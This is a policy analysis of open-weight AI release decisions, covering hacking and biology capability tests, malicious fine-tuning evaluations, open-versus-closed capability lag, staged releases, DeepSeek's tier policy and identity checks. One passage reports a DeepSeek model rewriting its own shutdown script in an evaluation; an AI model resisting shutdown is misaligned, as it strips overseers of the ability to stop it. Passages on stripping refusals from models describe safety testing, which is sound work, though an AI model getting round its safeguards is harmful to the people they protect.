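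## Capability tests as a warning before misuse appears

A capability test avoids the hardest part of tracing harm, because nobody has to work out which model an attacker used or what would have happened without it. A developer can also run the test before anyone else has the weights. Most release rules therefore depend on capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) examined the published safety policies of twelve leading developers. Nearly all of the policies set triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

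Such tests give stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a mock network, it has that ability, but if it fails, the reason may only be that its testers were unskilled. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

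### Testing the model that attackers could make

Testers can examine a hosted model as customers will use it, with its filters in place, but for an open-weight model they need to know what it could do after a stranger has modified it. How often the released version refuses dangerous requests is weak evidence of that. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that this resistance would not stop users who host the model themselves.

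In a worst-case test, testers act as an attacker with a chosen set of skills and budget. They make a private copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests, train it further in the dangerous field and measure what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this a crucial step before an open-weight release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that auditors need full access to the weights because they cannot assess the risks of modifying a model if they can only send it questions.

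### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The first prominent case was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then did the malicious fine-tuning themselves on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one copy to almost never refuse a request and gave others further training in biology or hacking.

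One biology test, made up of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why the modification matters. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. If OpenAI had tested only the released version, it would have recorded no ability.

The closed model used for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The three open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory know-how but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.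 In four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one of the three open-weight models scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. AISI and its research partners had more success filtering harmful material out of training data, which suggests that developers need to measure whether their own filtering worked.

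The extra hacking training on 264 practice challenges barely helped. The modified model still scored below o3, and neither could complete any of five mock network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of software for flaws, but that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

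According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to that decision.

The conclusion depends on how strong OpenAI's simulated attack was. The company used its best training methods, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets and simple tools may have led them to underestimate the model. The result can also go out of date, because anyone can combine the 2025 weights with training methods and software invented later.

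### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

CAISI (2026) describes the two main tests used. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table's average ExploitBench score for the leading US models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

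| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave full control of what code the target runs | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, it had a route through it that was put there deliberately, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

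The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the American services would still have to get past their safeguards, so the gap in the table is wider than the one a criminal would meet in practice.

The figures for Kimi K3 are better read as a minimum, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only some of their tests, and they did not report results for a maliciously fine-tuned version.

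One success in ten attempts is also a shaky basis for a threshold. Suppose a rule forbids publishing any model that completes the attack at least once in ten tries. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

so it would pass the test about one time in three. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 4%. An attacker can also keep trying, and would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

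The assessment contained no recommendation about publishing the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to the technology news site TechInformed. The assessment came only four days before the planned publication date, which would have left little time to run the missing tests even if Moonshot had wanted them.

### Measuring how far open models lag

AISI had more time for a study of the gap between open and closed models, also published in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. Eighteen tasks were suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and eight to an expert with at least ten years'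 experience. The models also made repeated attempts at The Last Ones and other simulated networks.

AISI estimated the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two release dates. The table shows the results and a newer one from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
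|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Three newer networks | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

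AISI's headline estimate in July was that open-weight models trailed closed frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated network, than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get their best performance.

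In July AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April, but by December one had. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. The differences are too small to show which model is better, but the results support AISI's view that the two are comparable.

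The best closed models were already more capable. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to solve it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

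Barry's estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. For general ability, AISI has cited outside data suggesting a lag of four to eight months, longer than Raschka's estimate. An agency that built a lag into a rule would have to measure it regularly for the particular skill.

### Misuse of closed models as a forecast

An agency could use this lag to apply the misuse trigger in time. Suppose criminals use a newly released closed model to break into hospitals by a method that earlier models could not carry out. If open-weight models usually catch up four to seven months later, the agency could expect the same attacks with downloaded models by then. It could restrict the release of equivalent weights before anyone publishes them, rather than wait for harm from a model that can no longer be withdrawn.

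The warning is shorter than the lag, because criminals need time to adopt the closed model and its provider needs time to find and report them:

warning time = lag − time until misuse − time until the report.

If misuse starts one month after release and the agency hears of it three months later, a lag of four to seven months leaves the agency zero to three months to act. Public threat reports can take much longer, and the EU's reporting deadlines help only after a company learns of an incident.

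A forecast from closed models also assumes that people will misuse open models in similar ways and to a similar extent, which may not hold if the models' safeguards differ. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its Mythos-class models, which have additional safeguards, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks. An open-weight model could therefore be seriously misused even if people had rarely misused its closed equivalent. The agency should act on observed misuse of closed models but take little reassurance from its absence.

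Downloaded models and apps may also attract different users. Someone who wants to avoid being watched has more reason to choose a downloaded model, while a casual fraudster may prefer whichever app is easiest. A capable model can also attract few users. Kimi K2 Thinking advanced the open-weight frontier, but CAISI found that a month after its release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss. Downloads are a rough guide to use, but differences that large suggest that test scores alone would poorly predict how many people misuse a model.

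The cost of using a model can make misuse more or less likely. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Criminals could therefore afford many more attempts with these other models than with the closed Claude models.

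But these costs assume that the user already has the hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and the compatible machine listed is a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Few criminals own one, which fits TeamT5's view that Kimi K3 is too expensive for hackers to run. Misuse of the largest open-weight models may therefore lag further behind their test scores until someone produces a smaller model with the same skills.

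The lag is a better guide to when a capability will become available than to how much harm will follow. Testing each closed model when it is released, or up to 30 days before under the voluntary arrangement in the White House order, would give an agency an earlier and more reliable warning than waiting for the first criminals to use the model.

### Using the lag to prepare

AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited period when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defences.

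Toner argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive over time, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner says a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so a permanent ban would have to cover more people and machines each year, becoming more intrusive and less effective.

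Toner does not conclude that developers should publish everything at once, since keeping frontier models private for a while lengthens the buffer. Forecasting a dangerous capability earlier also lengthens it, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with biological work. During the buffer, governments could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, encourage companies to build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier argued, similarly, that adaptation should complement limits on what models can do.

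These measures take very different amounts of time. A software company can fix a known flaw within four to seven months, but a hospital may not be able to replace its old equipment in that time, and a new vaccine would probably take longer still. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

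Still, the idea could supply a condition for lifting a restriction, which most conditional rules lack. An agency might delay the release of open-weight models that score above a certain level on hacking tests until the makers of widely used software had tested their products with the best closed models and fixed the flaws they found. The delay would also need a final date, because otherwise a slow software company could hold up a release indefinitely.

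### Who would use the capability

A test score does not show who could use the capability to cause harm. In a paper written as a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they design a test. The description covers six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

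The paper works through two examples. In the table they stand beside the attacker that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, described in the same terms.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group | OpenAI's assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Little beyond consumer apps | Can build tools around a model | Can retrain a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Basic | Enough to collect specialist data |
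| Organisation | Alone | Five people with an informal leader | Not specified |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Rented systems and commercial hacking tools | Strong training infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million or more for computing |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week | Not specified |

The researcher already knows the biology, so a quiz on biological facts would not measure the help that matters, which is with planning and solving practical problems. Zhang suggests testing for that help with experts as participants. The criminal group knows little about its targets, so a better test would measure whether the model speeds up its research over several sessions.

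Tests with human participants can measure this kind of help directly. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. The result applies to written tasks and to people like the participants. It does not show that these novices could carry out the work in a laboratory.

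Developers rarely describe attackers in this much detail. Of the twelve policies Zhang examined, the most specific came from the AI company Magic, which imagined a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" people, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. Two developers can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers, which makes their estimates of marginal risk hard to compare. Zhang also notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on the subject.

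The levels need sharper definitions before a regulator could use them. Zhang places the graduate researcher, who has used little besides consumer apps, at a level defined by the ability to run one's own model. Whether someone can run their own model is one of the most important distinctions for a rule about open weights.

Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. OpenAI's million-dollar attacker looks far-fetched by comparison, but once weights are public, an attacker with $1,000 could use a derivative that a wealthier group had paid to make. A worst-case test of an open-weight model should therefore pair an expert who modifies the model with a much less capable person who uses the result.

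## Releasing model weights in stages

A capability test can show what a model can do, but not how many people will use it to do harm. A developer can learn something about that by widening access in steps and watching what people do before it publishes the weights, much as Anthony Barrett proposed to NTIA. OpenAI released another set of weights at each step of its staged release of GPT-2, but in more recent staged releases the weights come last.

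### What a developer learns at each step

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the usual order of a staged release. Vetted outsiders get access first. Security teams try the model on their own software and patch the flaws it finds before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access. A developer may also let vetted safety researchers examine the weights to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. At this stage the developer learns how capable the model is when experts use it and how much work defenders have ahead of them, but very little about how criminals would use it, because it has tried to keep them out.

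The next stage is hosted access for the public. People use the model for their own purposes, and the provider can look for misuse that no tester thought of. Some companies also let customers train a model further without giving them the weights, as Thinking Machines does with Tinker. These customers can do more harm than people who only send questions, but the company can still revoke their access. Watching how these customers use the service is probably the closest a developer can get to seeing what people would do with the weights before releasing them.

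Once the weights are public, the developer can still learn about misuse from researchers, journalists and the police, but it can use that knowledge only for later models.

The developer normally decides when to move to the next step. Thinking Machines says that it will widen access only when the evidence supports it and that the steps need not end with publishing the weights. But it leaves open what evidence would justify each step, what should halt the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework that includes conditions for stopping.

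Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each group the developer gives access to may include people who will misuse it. Expanding access slowly limits that risk, but if the stages take too long, newer models will have made what the defenders learned out of date.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model's training had included exercises in finding software flaws, and its hacking ability grew faster than Z.AI expected. *GLM-5.3*, the company's documentation for the model, reports that it began to plan complete attacks that combined several steps. Z.AI and several Chinese security teams had also used the company's models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, the oldest of which was a flaw about 40 years old.

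Z.AI therefore held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned a two-week delay to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) gives the same timetable, which would put the release of the weights on 28 August. In a framework co-written with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues describe giving access first to vetted partners, then more widely, including through the hosted service, and then releasing the weights.

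The weights of Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* were public by 6 September. On that date, its Hugging Face model card showed 410,074 downloads in the past month. It also listed three versions that had been trained further and 37 compressed versions, which are easier to run on smaller machines.

Z.AI had announced a release date and a two-week evaluation by its partners, but neither the documentation nor the model card specifies a result that would have stopped the release. Z.AI could still have postponed publication if its partners had found something alarming. The model card contains scores on hacking tests but no findings from the evaluation. Two weeks is also short compared with the months investigators can take to uncover misuse.

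Delaying a release also hurts defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. A security team in that position would want the stronger model as soon as possible.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking.

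Z.AI kept some influence over the published weights through the licence. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.AI security review if they and their affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve-month period. This condition applies to only a few very large hosting companies, so a criminal running the model on a rented server needs no review. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* notes that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

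### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy of 3 December 2026, which the company took off its website within a day, is more specific about who decides and on what grounds. It separates approval of a hosted service from approval of published weights, so a model that qualifies for hosting does not automatically qualify for weight release.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. The higher figure is the relevant one for published weights, which can be run without those filters, and DeepSeek's policy requires tests without them.

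The tests cover four risk areas:

- cyberattacks, especially on a large scale;
- chemical and biological weapons, including help with designing, obtaining or spreading them;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large numbers of people or important decision-makers;
- loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its intended goals and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

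In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an account of the document by the Chinese technology site 智东西, lists these questions and the conditions for each tier.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
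| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient, internally documented safety margin, and committee approval |

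A red line is an outcome DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that keep working after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

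If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 观察者网 reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights.

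The committee that approves releases at L2 and L3 has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*), but none has a guaranteed seat. DeepSeek has also committed to publishing a summary of its test results and its reasons for each release. Outsiders could check the reasoning in that summary, but not the record of the safety margin, which is internal.

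### Where GLM-5.3 would fall

Z.AI's published scores show how DeepSeek's tiers might work in practice, though Z.AI is not bound by DeepSeek's policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns a tier in each risk area separately, so a model could be L1 in manipulation and L3 in hacking. Even within hacking, the tier can depend on the test. The table uses three tests from Z.AI's documentation and model card. Kimi K3 represents the open-weight models and Claude Mythos 5 represents the frontier.

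| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | Tier by this test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | L3 |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | L2 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours | 70 | 130 | 247 | L2 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 led Mythos 5 by about 11 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run. Another run could easily have reversed the order and so changed the tier. GLM-5.3 was well behind on the other two tests, which measure something closer to real harm. DeepSeek would have to decide how to combine such results, and a company that wanted to publish would have a reason to favour the tests on which its model did worse.

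### Green, yellow and red zones

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues sort models by their remaining risk rather than their rank among other models.

In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer may release the model in stages, limit downloads to approved users, or offer a hosted service while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line and the developer suspends the release.

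The harm a model could do depends on the settings in which people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it enables them to do. The model crosses the threshold when that potential harm exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous today and acceptable in two years if hospitals had replaced their vulnerable software in the meantime.

Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower capability threshold for weights than for a hosted model. A hosted service can turn some users away, but published weights are available to everyone at once, including teams with the money and skill to retrain the model.

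The framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but that release came three months before the framework and could not have followed it. The framework gives no numbers for the boundaries between zones. Two developers could agree on every test result and still put the same model in different zones because they disagree about how resilient society is.

### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

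*Beyond the Binary*, by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that developers should have to provide credible evidence that they can effectively reduce a model's risks before its weights are made public. More capable models should face stricter conditions. Transformer's article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future only verified users might be able to get the weights of some models. Those users could still pass the files on.

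Under this proposal, a credible threat of misuse is enough to restrict access. If police learned that a criminal group planned to use the next version of a model against water systems, the developer would have a reason to hold back the weights even though there was no incident to count. The developer would also have to judge how credible the threat was, since a rival could spread rumours to delay a competing release.

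The schemes differ in how much difference actual misuse could make.

| Scheme | What the decision depends on | Could observed misuse change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Evidence gathered at each step | Yes, before the weights are public, but it has set no stop condition |
| Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 | Two weeks of evaluation | Possibly, but Z.AI's model pages state no condition |
| DeepSeek | Ability compared with other models, then red lines | It could affect the risk analysis, but not the tier |
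| Tse and colleagues | Remaining risk and society's resilience | Yes, but after release only others can limit the harm |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Demonstrated safety and threats of misuse | Yes, and a credible threat is enough |

DeepSeek would follow news reports and research about its published models, and its committee would receive reports of major incidents. It would also record how likely each harm is and how much the release adds to it. A hundred confirmed break-ins carried out with one DeepSeek model could therefore raise the estimated risk of the next model, but they would not move a model from L1 to L2, because the tiers are based only on comparisons of ability.

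Tse and colleagues give misuse a more direct role. They suggest that developers watch for abuse of comparable hosted models, inspect derivatives on public sites and share warnings with one another. A developer could use this evidence to move a model into the red zone even after release. The sites that distribute the model, the companies that host it and the organisations that defend against attacks would then be responsible for responding.

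### When a rival's release lowers the tier

DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change when another developer publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek had an unpublished model in early August 2026 that scored 50% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 had scored 32.2%, so by that test DeepSeek's model would have been in L2 and would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, the same model would have dropped to L1, even though it would have been just as useful to an attacker.

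*Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A developer with lax standards could also loosen the limits on what every company that uses relative tiers may publish.

The usual reply is that the marginal risk has also fallen. Suppose the first open-weight model at some level of hacking ability causes 100 extra attacks a year. A second model of the same ability might add only five, because most of the attackers already have the first. Withholding the second would prevent those five attacks but deny the model to all its legitimate users. The developer has a good case for publishing it, even though the extra attacks would then total 105 a year.

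This reply works only if the older model is a full substitute. Kimi K3 seems too expensive for most criminals to run, but GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is only about a quarter of its size. Suppose a developer made a model of GLM-5.3's size that was slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3. It would be in L1 for hacking, but it could give most of Kimi K3's hacking ability to people who can't afford to run Kimi K3, so the added harm might be large.

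Thinking Machines' own tests, four outside organisations and a worst-case fine-tuning study found no dangerous ability in its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company considered this finding necessary but not sufficient, so it also asked whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting and running them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

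A different problem with the boundary between L2 and L3 is that it rises when closed models improve, even if nobody has published comparable weights. Suppose a DeepSeek model equals the best closed model in June and is therefore in L3. If an American company launches a much stronger hosted model in July, the DeepSeek model falls to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin. The reply about added harm does not apply here, because criminals have no new substitute: the American model has safeguards, and its provider can close their accounts.

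When a rival publishes a more capable model, relative tiers also make similar models easier to release right away, before defenders have had much chance to adapt. Under Tse and colleagues' zones, a model would instead become easier to release as defences improved. DeepSeek could keep its tiers and remove much of this weakness by also requiring a red-line analysis at L1, unless a sound one already existed for the stronger model used as the comparison. This would add little work for models far below the frontier, since one analysis could cover many of them.

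### What a quiet trial proves

Suppose a developer gives 3,000 people access to a hosted model and finds no misuse. If p is the share of people who would misuse it, the chance that a trial with n independently chosen users contains no misusers is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the misuse rate is 1 in 1,000 users, the chance of seeing no misuse among 3,000 users is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial with no observed misuse therefore rules out rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n cases without an event.

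A rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low, but among three million downloaders it would mean 3,000 misusers.

| Users in a quiet trial | Highest misuse rate not ruled out | Misusers among three million downloaders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be far lower. But these limits hold only if the provider notices every misuser. If it notices only a quarter of them, the limit for 3,000 users rises to 4 in 1,000, or 12,000 people among three million. A short trial makes detection harder, because someone may spend the first two weeks learning what the model can do before misusing it. The calculation also counts all misusers equally, although one competent attacker may do more damage than a thousand people who write insulting messages.

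The choice of users matters even more. Suppose 1 in 1,000 downloaders would misuse the model, but only 1 in 100,000 vetted testers would, because the developer chose security companies and universities. A trial with 3,000 of these testers would have about a 97% chance of showing no misuse. That chance would be 100% if no downloader or tester would ever misuse the model, so a trial without misuse barely helps the developer tell the two cases apart.

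Someone who thought them equally likely before the trial should still give the worse one a probability of about 49% afterwards. If the 3,000 users had been a random sample of future downloaders, and the provider had noticed all misuse, that probability would have fallen to about 5%.

Open hosted access gives the developer something closer to a random sample of future users than vetted access does, but people who want to avoid being watched will wait for the weights. Admitting more users to the hosted service wouldn't correct for their absence, because they would still avoid it.

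Finding misuse in a trial is much more informative than finding none. If investigators confirmed that six of 3,000 users had misused the model, the same rate among three million downloaders would mean 6,000 misusers. The true figure would probably be higher because the boldest misusers may have stayed away from the trial. A developer could therefore announce before the trial that if investigators confirmed even one case of severe misuse, it would keep the weights private until it had found and fixed the cause. If the trial revealed no misuse, the developer would still have to base its decision mainly on worst-case tests.

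## Ending anonymous access to hosted models

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to misuse by requiring users to identify themselves. It can't do this once people run their own copies. The information it asks for determines what it learns about users and whom it stops.

### From a phone number to a vetted organisation

| Check | What the provider learns | Whom it is most likely to deter |
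|---|---|---|
| Email address | An address that may be minutes old | Almost nobody |
| Phone number | A number that a phone company may be able to link to a name | People who open accounts in bulk |
| Payment details | A card or account that a bank can link to a name | Casual users who do not want to pay or leave a trail |
| Identity document and selfie | Name, date of birth, face and country of issue | People afraid of being traced, and banned users trying to return |
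| Business documents | Registered name, address, tax number and intended use | Invented companies |
| Vetted access | Who the organisation is and why it wants the model | Anyone without a recognised reason to use it |

Identity checks deter some people who would not ask for help with a crime under their own name. They also make it easier to keep out people who ask anyway and are banned. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, so a banned user would need somebody else's document to return. Criminals can defeat any of these checks by stealing a verified account or buying one from its owner.

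An identity check does not show what a user intends to do. The consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service might well have passed one. Under vetted access, the provider also considers the applicant's purpose. Anthropic chose the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI make organisations register to use their models most capable of hacking. A provider could similarly limit a biology model to laboratories whose safety arrangements it had checked, though a new company might struggle to qualify.

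### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its developer interface in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation could unlock advanced models by having someone show a government-issued identity document. OpenAI now asks for business documents, personal identification or both, depending on the product. Some models also require a separate review. An organisation that fails keeps the access it already had. OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for identification too. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says this is to make sure they are eligible to use its services.

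Anthropic began verifying some users' identities in April 2026 and later added checks on businesses. *Identity verification on Claude* lists the purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's policies and meeting legal obligations. The checks apply to "a few use cases", which Anthropic does not name. Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, a separate company, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

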